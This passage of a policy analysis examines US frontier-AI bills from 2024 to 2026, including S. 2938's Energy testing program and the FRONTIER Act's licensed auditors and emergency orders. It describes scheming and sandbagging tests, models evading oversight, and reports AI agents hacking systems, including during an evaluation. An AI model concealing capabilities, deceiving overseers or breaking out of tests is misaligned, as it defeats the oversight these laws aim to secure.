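The support for the voluntary bills is better evidence. Three leading frontier developers endorsed H.R. 9497, and H.R. 9363 passed its committee with no votes against it. A bill that could stop those companies' releases would probably have had a harder time, even with the same sponsors and a full year. Still, light duties were not enough to get a bill enacted. S. 4178 required nothing of developers and had industry support and sponsors from both parties, yet a few senators kept it out of the defense bill.

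## How would the Department of Energy program in the 2025 bill work?

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), S. 2938, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced on 29 September 2025, would make federal testing compulsory for every developer of a frontier model. The Secretary of Energy would set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program within 90 days of the law's passage. A developer that refused to take part, or to hand over its code, training data or model weights when the Secretary asked, could not release its model. The voluntary Commerce bills of 2024 would not have required companies to share any of this material.

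The bill's stated purpose is to collect evidence for Congress, which would use the "empirical data, lessons, and insights" from the tests to write permanent rules later. That helps explain why the bill has no safety standard and a built-in end date, both of which would be odd in an ordinary regulatory law.

### Who would have to take part

The bill applies to any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its purpose. The earlier S. 5616 also required that a model be general-purpose or designed for one of several dangerous fields, so it would not have covered a very large weather model, as this bill would. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress passed a joint resolution approving it, which needs the same votes and presidential signature as a bill. *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier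 AI*, an article in the identity technology trade publication Biometric Update, presents this as a way to keep the threshold in line with reality. The process would be slow, since the department could not extend the rules to smaller models on its own, however capable they became.

A developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or "substantially modifies" such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce, including someone who is only taking steps to start a training run. S. 5616 would have covered a small company that gives an open model a little extra training. The word "substantially" would probably exclude that company from the 2025 bill, but the bill doesn't define how much modification is substantial.

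The duty to take part does not depend on releasing a model. A company that trained a frontier model and used it only for its own research would apparently have to join the program, whereas S. 5616 would not have subjected it to any review. The company might argue that internal use is not use in interstate commerce, but that would be hard to argue for a business with customers across the country. The department could request materials during training. It could not order the company to stop using the model, though it could have the company fined for withholding the materials.

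The Secretary of Energy could request whatever was necessary to carry out the program. The bill's examples include the model's underlying code, training data, weights, the software through which people use it, and details of its design and training. Developers would not have to register, or notify anyone before they started training or released a model, so the department would have to find out for itself which developers to ask. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Senator Hawley's office described the bill as requiring developers to submit product information before deployment, but the bill's text requires them to submit it only on request.

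### What the tests would look for

The program would collect data on how likely a given model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The bill defines this as an incident that involves:

- a loss-of-control scenario;
- a risk that a foreign adversary, a terrorist organization or another adversary of the U.S. government will turn the system into a weapon;
- a threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure;
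- a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets;
- scheming behavior.

An attempt at any of these would also count. The list goes beyond the weapons and cyber threats in S. 5616 by including loss of control and scheming, which concern what a model does by itself.

The bill defines loss of control very broadly. The definition includes a system that behaves contrary to its instructions, deviates from its operators' rules, works beyond its intended scope, changes its own safety constraints without permission, pursues goals its designers did not intend, or subverts attempts to oversee it or shut it down. The last item, the only one that mentions harm, covers a system that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity". The word "otherwise" suggests that the drafters assumed the earlier items were harmful too, but they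 didn't write that. Read literally, the definition includes a chatbot that answers in French after a user's company has told it to answer in English. The testers would need their own severity scale, because without one every model would produce thousands of incidents.

Scheming is a narrower term for a system deceiving the people who design or operate it, for example by hiding its true capabilities and objectives or trying to get around oversight. A model that lied to customers on its operator's instructions would not be scheming. To test for scheming, the red team might tell a model that high scores on a chemistry exam will lead to restrictions on its use, then check whether it starts giving wrong answers to questions it can solve. If a model can hide its abilities, the other tests also become harder to interpret, since a low score on a weapons test might mean that the model is incapable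 or that it is concealing something. Testers who have the weights are more likely to find out which, because they can retrain the model to perform as well as it can. This is a good argument for the bill's demanding list of materials.

The category on liberties, competition and jobs fits badly into a testing program. A laboratory can measure whether a model drafts contracts as well as a young lawyer, but not whether law firms will then hire fewer young lawyers, which depends on prices, clients and the firms' own choices. The wording is also clumsy, because the "and" could mean that a model has to damage all three before the incident counts. Both sponsors cared about this category, mentioning labor and civil liberties in their statements on the bill but not biological or chemical weapons.

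### Red teams, secrecy and superintelligence

Under S. 2938, government testers would examine the model themselves, whereas S. 5616 relied on developers to test their own models. The program's methods would have to match or exceed the jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) that experts expect in the real world, and its red teams would need expertise "comparable to sophisticated malicious actors". Where feasible, the program would also arrange independent third-party assessments and "blind" evaluations. The bill doesn't define "blind", but the word usually means that testers don't know whose model they are examining, which keeps them from favoring a company.

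Much of this work would be classified. Secrecy would let the testers compare a model's answers with real weapons information and would keep a successful attack method from spreading, but it would also limit who learned the results. Each developer would get a formal report identifying the risks and safety measures. If that report were classified, the engineers who had to fix the model might need security clearances to read it. The bill provides for reports to developers and Congress but not to the public, although Blumenthal promised that the program would give "the public" the information it needed to benefit from AI.

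The program would also study artificial superintelligence. The bill defines this as AI that can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches in pursuit of broad objectives, match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains, and potentially modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. A system that could "easily be modified" to do all three would also count. This is a lower bar than the term usually implies, because an AI that only equaled people at most tasks could qualify. In *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, Senator Marsha Blackburn's office quoted a supporter who described superintelligence as AI that would "drastically exceed" human abilities "along all dimensions".

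If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the program would develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". Nationalization would presumably mean the government taking over AI companies or their most advanced projects. The bill requires only a proposal, which Congress could ignore, and an actual takeover would need another law or some separate authority. Biometric Update called the clause perhaps the most controversial in the bill and reported that the sponsors considered planning for extreme scenarios a strength. An investor might still be alarmed that a federal department had to draft such a plan. But a government that believed superintelligence was close would probably consider nationalization anyway, and it would do so with less care if nobody had worked through the options.

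### Is it a license?

The bill contains no safety criteria and no procedure for clearance, so its text does not support several early reports that described it as an approval system. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), a model could not reach consumers until it "meets the bill's required safety criteria", and developers would pay fines for operating without "government clearance". Biometric Update wrote of "pre-market approvals".

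Section 4 prohibits anyone from deploying an advanced system unless they are taking part in the program and have provided the materials the Secretary asked for. It does not require the system to be safe. Suppose a developer hands over everything, the red team finds that the model will explain how to disable a regional power grid, and the program sends the developer a report recommending that it contain the model. The developer could still release the model the next day without violating the bill. A second developer with a harmless model would violate the bill by releasing it while refusing to hand over the training data the Secretary had requested.

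The program is a testing duty, enforced by a ban on release for developers who do not cooperate. The Secretary would have more influence over releases than this suggests, because the bill never defines "participate". An ambitious Secretary could decide that a developer has not participated until the red team has finished its work. The bill sets no deadline for the tests, unlike S. 5616, which put a time limit on each review. It also sets no limit on the number of requests and provides no appeal, so the department could hold up a release for months by asking for more data. To prevent this, a developer would have to persuade a court that the requests were not "necessary to carry out the program".

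Coyle (2025) came close to this reading in *S 2938 Introduced*, a review on a blog about chemical security rules. He wrote that the bill does not let the Department of Energy regulate AI developers, but that the duty to provide information, backed by a penalty, makes it "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would be certain to grow into an active one. He added that nothing in the bill prohibits the department from regulating. That last point proves little, because an agency can regulate only if Congress gives it the power. His prediction that the scheme would grow is stronger, because a department that already held the weights of every frontier model would be the obvious place for Congress to assign licensing later.

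| | S. 5616 (Commerce) | S. 2938 (Energy) |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests | The developer | The government's program |
| Time limit | 90 days for each review | None |
| After a bad result | Office may forbid release | Developer gets a report and may release |
| Fine | Up to $1 million a day | At least $1 million a day |
| Prison | Up to 10 years for releasing a forbidden model | None |
| Authorized money | $50 million | None |

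The same figure is the maximum fine in S. 5616 and the minimum in S. 2938. At the minimum rate, a full year of violation would cost $365 million, less than 2 percent of sales for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue. Such a company might pay that much to keep its best model on the market, although Biometric Update judged the figure high enough to hurt even the largest companies. S. 2938 sets no maximum, so the main deterrent would be the risk of a far larger fine, limited perhaps only by the Constitution's ban on excessive fines. The bill doesn't specify who would set the amount or how.

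The minimum penalty could ruin a small developer, and it would apply even to an honest mistake. The timing also adds to the risk. The ban has no starting date of its own, so it would presumably apply from the day the law took effect, up to 90 days before there was a program to join. A company that already offered a model above the threshold could violate the ban during that period just by continuing to provide access. The department could hardly punish a company for not joining a program that didn't exist, but a careful drafter would have included a transition period.

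### Secrets, money and the limits of testing

The most detailed criticism of the program came in April 2026, when the Foundation for American Innovation, a center-right technology think tank, published *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026). The paper responded to a much larger draft bill in which Blackburn had included the same program. The think tank worried mainly about theft. A frontier model's weights may represent billions of dollars of research in a file that fits on a thumb drive, and a copy in government hands gives foreign spies a second place to steal them from. The think tank counted 159 successful intrusions at the Department of Energy between 2010 and 2014. It also cited the 2020 Russian breach of the department's business networks and a July 2025 attack on the Kansas City plant that makes most of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons.

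These breaches were of business networks, and the department would presumably run classified tests on classified systems, so they don't show that the weights would be easy to steal. The Secretary might also send testers to the developer's data center instead of taking a copy. But the bill requires neither precaution. It has no security standard for the materials, no rule on who in the department may see them and no requirement to destroy them after a test. Coyle pointed out that it also doesn't limit how the department shares them, including in response to requests under the Freedom of Information Act. The act's exemptions for trade secrets and classified documents would cover most of what developers fear losing, but developers would still have to rely on officials to apply them correctly. A short confidentiality clause would address much of this criticism without weakening the tests.

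The bill also provides no money for the program. The Department of Energy would have to hire red teams with the skills of sophisticated attackers, or borrow them from other work, and have the program running in three months. The Foundation for American Innovation called this an unfunded mandate. Congress could still fund the program in a spending law, but unlike S. 5616, this bill doesn't give the spending committees a figure. A program without staff would be worse for developers than for the government, because developers could not release anything until they had participated, and the department might have nobody to test their models.

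The think tank's remaining objection was that a testing program at Energy would wastefully duplicate the work of CAISI, which already tests models at the Department of Commerce and has relationships with developers and the national laboratories. S. 2938 doesn't mention CAISI or explain how the two would divide the work, and a developer could end up giving the same model to both. The think tank also argued that the creation of CAISI had "settled this debate" in favor of voluntary testing. That argument is weaker, because a department's decision to rename an institute cannot settle what Congress may require, and companies can withdraw from voluntary testing.

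Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI raised a different problem. Biometric Update quotes him as warning that "pre-deployment testing is important, but it is not enough", and he wanted developers to report harmful events after release as well. Simple arithmetic supports him. If testers run 1,000 independent trials of a model and see no incident, they can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the true rate is below about 0.3 percent:

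(1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 0.05.

A model that performs a million similar tasks a day could stay within that limit and still cause up to 3,000 incidents daily. Real use also differs from testing in unplanned ways. Although the bill pays close attention to "adverse AI incidents", it doesn't require developers to report them when they happen. The Secretary could request this information and would update Congress every year. By contrast, the senators' own 2023 framework made incident reporting a condition of a license.

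### Why Energy, and for how long?

Within 360 days of the law's passage, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a detailed plan for federal oversight of advanced AI. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures, "licensing requirements" and oversight structures, all based on the test results. It would also suggest any government changes that might be needed, such as a new office in an existing agency, a new agency or more funding. The senators did not present the Department of Energy as the permanent regulator. If the department took the full 90 days to set up the program, it would have about nine months to test models and write the plan. The Secretary would update the plan at least once a year, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

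The Secretary would also outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically and continuously. S. 2938 contains no hardware rules, but it calls for a proposal that could lead to rules much more intrusive than those in S. 5616.

Congress would not have to act on any of the recommendations. If it did nothing for seven years, the program would close, and the bill doesn't specify what would then happen to the ban on release. The clause that ends the program leaves Section 4 in place, so read literally, the bill could still require developers to participate in the closed program. A court would more likely treat that duty as having lapsed.

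Neither senator publicly explained the choice of Energy when they introduced the bill. Hawley spoke of "common-sense testing and oversight", and Blumenthal said only that "a federal entity" would be on the lookout, which could mean an office in any department. The sponsors' memo, as quoted in Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025), describes the tests but not why they would be at Energy. Biometric Update gave the usual reason, the department's expertise in supercomputing and national security research, and called the choice "both pragmatic and provocative". Romney and his colleagues had made the same case for Energy in 2024 before they chose Commerce. That argument fits this bill better than theirs, because Hawley and Blumenthal wanted the government to do the testing itself and keep it classified.

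The sponsors also didn't explain why they had dropped their 2023 design, in which an independent body would have licensed developers. One possible reason is that their 2023 framework didn't specify the grounds for refusing a license. S. 2938 puts research before rules, so lawmakers who eventually wrote a licensing standard would have several years of test results to work from. Politics may also have mattered. Axios noted that the White House was warning that regulation could slow innovation, and a temporary program in an existing department is easier for reluctant colleagues to accept than a new agency. Hawley had also doubted in 2023 that a new agency would stay independent of the companies. These are guesses about motive, but the bill clearly keeps the 2023 design as an option the Secretary might recommend.

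The Secretary of Energy would be advising Congress on whether to take oversight away from the Secretary's own department. A Secretary who liked the program would have a reason to recommend keeping it, and one who disliked regulation could recommend very little of it. The bill requires the plan to draw on the test data, but the same finding, such as that a model sometimes deceives its operators, could support a license, a voluntary standard or more research.

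Brad Carson, who had also welcomed S. 5616, praised the bill despite its provisional design. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, he called it a "serious attempt at creating transparency, accountability, and guardrails" and noted that Congress had spent much of the previous year debating whether to do away with regulations for the industry. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* also contrasted the bill with the Trump administration, whose AI Action Plan of July 2025 had put innovation and the removal of barriers ahead of safety rules.

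### The Department of Energy AI Act

An earlier bill, the *Department of Energy AI Act*, aimed to make the department a leading developer of AI. Joe Manchin of West Virginia, an independent who chaired the Senate's energy committee, and Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, proposed it on 10 July 2024. Its findings give the argument for choosing Energy that S. 2938 lacks. The department has 17 national laboratories with more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers. It has led the world in building supercomputers for decades, and it holds large collections of scientific data, including secret data on nuclear weapons, that could be used to train frontier models.

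The bill would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in total. The department would have used the money to assemble training data, buy and build computing systems, and develop its own "best-in-class" models for science and national security. The laboratories would have hosted at least eight AI research centers, each receiving at least $30 million a year, and the department would have hired and trained at least 500 new researchers. Other parts of the bill dealt with the electricity that data centers consume and with using AI to speed up energy permits.

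The bill also contained an AI risk program that listed some dangers similar to those in the later S. 2938. The Secretary would have categorized the ways AI can produce secret information, help make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, write malware, or undermine public trust. The list also included AI that deceives its human operator or acts on its own against human intentions, which is close to what Hawley and Blumenthal later called scheming and loss of control. The Department of Energy would have consulted the Department of Commerce and four security agencies and departments on this work.

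Manchin and Murkowski's 2024 bill would not have required any company to submit a model. The department would have sought partnerships with private firms and protected the information they shared, as existing law requires. AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) therefore lists the bill as applying mainly to the government, and as defunct, since it died with that Congress. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would give the department the power over developers that the earlier bill lacked, but none of the large funding it offered. The two bills would have worked better together, although the department would then have been testing companies' models that competed with its own.

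### What became of S. 2938

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. That committee oversees the Department of Commerce, but the bill would give a new power to the Department of Energy. In June 2026, LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a page on a bill-tracking site, still listed the referral as the latest action.

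Senator Blackburn's office gave the program a second possible way to become law by including it in an outline for a national AI law in December 2025. The following March, Blackburn released a full draft of nearly 300 pages, which also covered copyright, chatbots for children and lawsuits over harmful AI. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) reported that the draft would incorporate Hawley's Energy program. That same month, she became a cosponsor of S. 2938 itself. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) said her support might help because she sat on the Commerce Committee and chaired one of its subcommittees, but that opposition from the AI industry could still stop the bill. Including the program in the larger draft gave it more publicity but also tied it to copyright disputes unrelated to testing.

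In September 2026, after several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had warned publicly about existential risks from AI, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote. They argued that "rogue AI agent swarms" hacking into public websites had removed any doubt about the threat to the country's computer networks. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The hacking made their case for government tests stronger than it had been a year earlier, but it supported this bill less well, because a developer could still release a model that had hacked its way out of a test.

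House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after the November elections, and President Trump dismissed the warnings as a hoax. In the Senate, the two Republicans best placed to move S. 2938, Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, were negotiating with Amy Klobuchar over a competing bill. That bill would give testing powers to the Secretary of Commerce, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

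At a Senate hearing on 30 September, two weeks after the letter, Hawley promoted another remedy. He said that AI agents are products and that companies should pay for the damage when they design them recklessly. He also rejected any role for the companies in writing the rules, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. By November he had joined Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, on the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Crowell & Moring list among the bills that would let people sue over hacking by AI agents. He had not necessarily given up on testing, since in 2023 he wanted both lawsuits and a license. S. 2938 will expire on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

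## What powers would the 2026 bills give the Commerce Department?

The main House proposals of 2026 would have the Commerce Department license auditors instead of AI models. A developer would hire a private auditor, called an independent verification organization, to judge whether the developer was controlling its worst risks well enough. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, set out this design in a June discussion draft and revised it in a July bill, the FRONTIER Act. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model in an emergency.

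By then, requiring licenses for models had become harder to propose. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had disclaimed mandatory licensing and cut the government's early access to certain models from the 90 days first planned to 30, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. Outside auditing had more support. Dario Amodei of Anthropic responded to the order by proposing mandatory third-party testing, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said both large developers and safety advocates supported third-party audits.

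### The June draft

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, the U.S. House draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026, would cover companies that had trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations and had more than $50 million in revenue the previous year. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue would count as large and have heavier duties.

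Within a year of the law's passage, each large developer would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework would explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, reduces the danger, protects the weights from theft, and decides whether to release the model or use it internally. Every covered developer would also have to publish a report on each new model by the day of its release.

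The draft is concerned with "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. The model would have to do this in one of three ways:

- by giving help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that is not publicly available;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
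- by evading the control of its developer or user.

S. 5616 had left out the last of these.

A developer would have 15 days to tell CAISI about a critical safety incident, such as the theft of weights or a loss of control over a model. These incidents also include any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures". A literal reading could require a report each time a user tricked a chatbot into answering a question it should have refused.

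CAISI would license the auditors and could revoke their licenses. Twice a year, an auditor would check whether a large developer was obeying the law and its own framework, and whether the framework was good enough. Developers could face fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The U.S. Attorney General could sue to collect them, and so could state attorneys general who had signed up to receive the reports.

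The draft would let CAISI charge fees to auditors and large developers on top of its authorized funding, but would not let it stop a release. If an auditor found that a violation posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the auditor would have to tell the Attorney General within seven days, and the Attorney General could ask a court to order the company to comply. Because this process depends on a violation, it would be hard to use against a company that followed every rule and still built a dangerous model.

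The draft also contains a clause that could undermine its own enforcement. If a company gives CAISI information under the center's list of duties, no government may use that information to regulate the company. Those duties include receiving audit results and referring violations to the Attorney General. The drafters probably meant to protect what companies share voluntarily, but a developer facing a fine could argue that the clause also protects audit reports.

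CAISI's new legal basis, the developers' duties and the audits would all end three years after the law passed, unless Congress renewed them. The draft's ban on state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop models would end then too, unless renewed. Developers would have a year to publish frameworks and hire auditors, so the system might run for only two years before it expired.

### From the draft to the FRONTIER Act

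Saxena reported that the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill, so its drafters split it up. The safety rules became the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July with two more members from each party. The House sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and, for the parts under its jurisdiction, the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

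| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a licensed auditor | Developers with over $500 million in revenue the previous year | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Who licenses the auditors | Director of CAISI | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
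| Power to stop a model | None, apart from court orders to comply | Emergency orders by the Secretary |
| Authorized money | $100 million a year for three years | None |
| End date | Three years after passage | None |

The bill divides developers into three tiers. Any company that trains a model above the compute threshold would have to publish a report when it released the model and report incidents. A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to register with the Under Secretary, publish a safety framework, and hire an outside firm each year to check that it was following the framework. It would normally also have to send the government a quarterly summary of the risks from using its models internally. The largest companies would also need a licensed auditor to judge whether their frameworks were adequate.

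The bill's tiers of obligations depend on computing power, revenue and spending, although Saxena wrote that the bill sets obligations according to what a system can do. A company could spend $20 billion on a powerful model and remain in the lowest tier because it had earned less than $50 million. If it never released the model, its only regular duty would be to report incidents.

The registration rule would bar a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model without a current filing. This falls short of a licensing power, because the filing covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives the Under Secretary no grounds to reject a complete one.

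The Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on LessWrong, points out. This conflicts with the bill's instruction that the Under Secretary take into account gains in training efficiency. Such gains are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let developers reach a dangerous level of ability with fewer operations.

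The bill replaced the draft's vague item about failed safeguards with two narrower ones: actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, except in a test designed to provoke such deception. It also added cyber weapons to the kinds of weapons a model might help someone build. The draft would have required developers to hire a licensed auditor within a year, even if CAISI hadn't licensed any. Under the bill, the year would start only once a licensed auditor was available.

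### What an auditor would decide

A licensed auditor would judge whether a developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". In the bill, this means that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Gary Marcus proposed a similar test to senators in 2023, but he wanted a federal agency to apply it before release.

The test is simple but hard to apply. Suppose an auditor values a model's benefits at $50 billion and thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that it will contribute to a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $1 billion, so the model passes. If a second auditor puts the chance at one in ten, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails. Nobody can yet measure such a probability well enough to show which auditor is right. The test also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous,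 which a fixed limit on risk would not.

To get a license, an auditor would have to submit its methods to the Under Secretary and show that it was independent of the AI industry. A licensed auditor could demand a developer's unredacted records and access to its staff and systems. At least every six months, the auditor would send a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response to any recommendations, and the auditor would have another seven to give an opinion on whether the response was adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to send the government its response with the auditor's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the report.

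The bill does not expressly require the developer to carry out the recommendations. The developer could respond that it intends to do little, publish the auditor's criticism, and keep the model on the market. It would break the law only if it lied about its plans, missed a deadline or violated another rule. The Under Secretary might be able to require some corrective action through regulations, which must cover the "circumstances mandating corrective action". But that phrase appears among the rules for licensing auditors, so a developer could argue that it applies only to auditors.

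*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking power as "narrow". The power is narrow in subject but would probably have broad effects. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for every large developer's framework and decide which auditing methods were good enough for a license. An ambitious official could use these two powers to turn a system of private review into something close to federal safety standards, while one who disliked regulation could approve almost any method.

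### Who would choose and pay the auditors?

The main objection to this design is that developers would choose and pay their own auditors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the banks' own securities, and the agencies gave high ratings to many that later failed. The pressure on AI auditors could be worse because few companies spend $10 billion on AI in three years, so an auditor that lost one client could lose much of its income. The FRONTIER Act does not bar developers from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one.

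Auditors would have to disclose where their money came from, and the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, would report every year on whether the auditors were independent. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, including to check an earlier one.

The best protection is that the Under Secretary would have to revoke an auditor's license if models it had verified proved inadequately controlled, unless the auditor had spotted the problem and recommended a remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Auditors would therefore have a strong reason to put their concerns in writing. This works only if the Under Secretary learns of the failure and is willing to act. If there were few licensed auditors, the government might hesitate to revoke a license because doing so might leave several developers without an auditor.

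Fear of lawsuits would give auditors little additional reason to be careful. The bill protects licensed auditors from claims over a catastrophe unless the victim proves willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Few firms would take the work without some protection, because the damages from a single disaster could bankrupt them. But the bill would also shield an auditor that had merely been careless from victims' claims.

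The bill itself sets stricter conflict-of-interest rules for the simpler kind of audit. The firm that checks each year whether a large developer is following its own framework could not have a financial interest in the developer, and its payment could not depend on the result. The bill doesn't directly impose these bans on the licensed auditors, who would make the more important judgment, and leaves their conflicts of interest to regulation. Congress could extend both bans to the licensed auditors. It could go further by having Commerce collect fees from developers and assign the auditors. Developers could then no longer choose their auditors, but Commerce would have to ensure there were enough to assign.

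### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". S. 5616, from 2024, would have let Commerce veto only a model's release. The FRONTIER Act's power would apply to companies of any size, and the Secretary could use it without waiting for the regulations or an auditor's report.

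The Secretary would start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary view of the danger. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this if there was no time. The order would take effect at once and last up to 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing inside the department, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide the case. If both took the full time, only five days would remain to replace the provisional order with a final one, which requires a written finding. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it as often as the facts justified.

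Except for constitutional claims, courts could not hear a challenge to a provisional order until the final order was issued, so one official could stop a company from using its main product for six weeks. After the final order, the company could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn the order if it was unlawful or arbitrary. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and people who did so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years, the same maximum as in S. 5616.

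The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, these definitions would let the Secretary act against any model that posed such a chance today, even if the harm was years away. That would give the Secretary a general power to withdraw dangerous models, rather than a power reserved for emergencies. A court might give more weight to the ordinary meaning of "imminent", which suggests that disaster must be close.

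An order would also cover later versions of the model and new models trained substantially on its outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly worked with them to evade the order. Someone unconnected to the developer who had already downloaded an open model's weights and was running it independently would not be covered.

The bill would make these orders the only way for the government, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. In June 2026, the administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models from the public. Lau and colleagues reported that members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis, and that Commerce rescinded the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. Under the bill, a similar step based on catastrophic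 risk would need written reasons, notice to Congress within three days and an end date. But a President might still be able to use export controls for another reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. If these powers had been in force, OpenAI would have had to report any loss of control of a frontier model within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. An emergency order would have been harder to justify, because the Secretary would have needed to find a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

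*Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that after the attack, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who had cosponsored the bill, sought new language on containing models and a committee vote in September. The June draft had come closer to what he wanted, because it required each framework to cover the risk that a model in internal use would get around an oversight mechanism. The FRONTIER Act dropped that risk from its list.

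### The office and Trahan's revisions

The FRONTIER Act creates the post of Under Secretary for AI Security only in its list of definitions, which says the Secretary will appoint the official. The bill does not set up an office, allow experts to be hired outside the normal rules, or authorize any money. Registration fees would pay only for running the register. The new official would still have to write three sets of regulations within 180 days, license auditors, and review every incident report from a developer.

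The bill also gives no role to CAISI, which already has staff who test models. A separate House bill, H.R. 9363, would place CAISI's successor under a different official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Innovation (House Science Committee, 2026). If both bills passed unchanged, the technical staff and the legal powers would be in different parts of Commerce, which could cooperate but would not be guaranteed to.

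On 19 November, Trahan announced revisions to the bill that would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department under an assistant secretary. This answers the complaint that the bill had barely created an office, although an assistant secretary normally ranks below an under secretary.

The revisions would also add corrective orders, which would require a developer to fix a specific weakness. The July text gave the government few options between receiving an unfavorable audit report and issuing an emergency order to shut down a model. Officials would probably use corrective orders more readily than emergency ones.

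The July bill would permanently stop states from placing new duties on developers related to catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The third change in Trahan's revisions would instead make the federal rules a minimum and leave stricter state laws in force. Developers would then have to satisfy both Commerce and any state with stricter rules, but states could maintain strong oversight even if the Commerce Secretary did not.

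### Why Commerce?

The House sponsors said more about which companies to regulate than about which department should do it. In a statement quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, Rep. Jay Obernolte praised the bill's focus on "the largest developers and most advanced models" and promised companies clear rules, but gave no reason for choosing Commerce. Cosponsor Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said in a statement from Obernolte's office that comments from researchers and civil society had made the bill more targeted than the June draft.

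The choice of Commerce is easier to understand in the June draft, which builds on CAISI. The center was already in Commerce and already worked with developers, and the draft requires it to consult the departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security on its evaluations. Licensing auditors would also be less work for the department than testing every model. Commerce would need enough experts to judge the auditors, but not enough to repeat their work for each company. This reasoning is weaker for the July bill, which leaves CAISI out.

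### The Senate talks and other proposals

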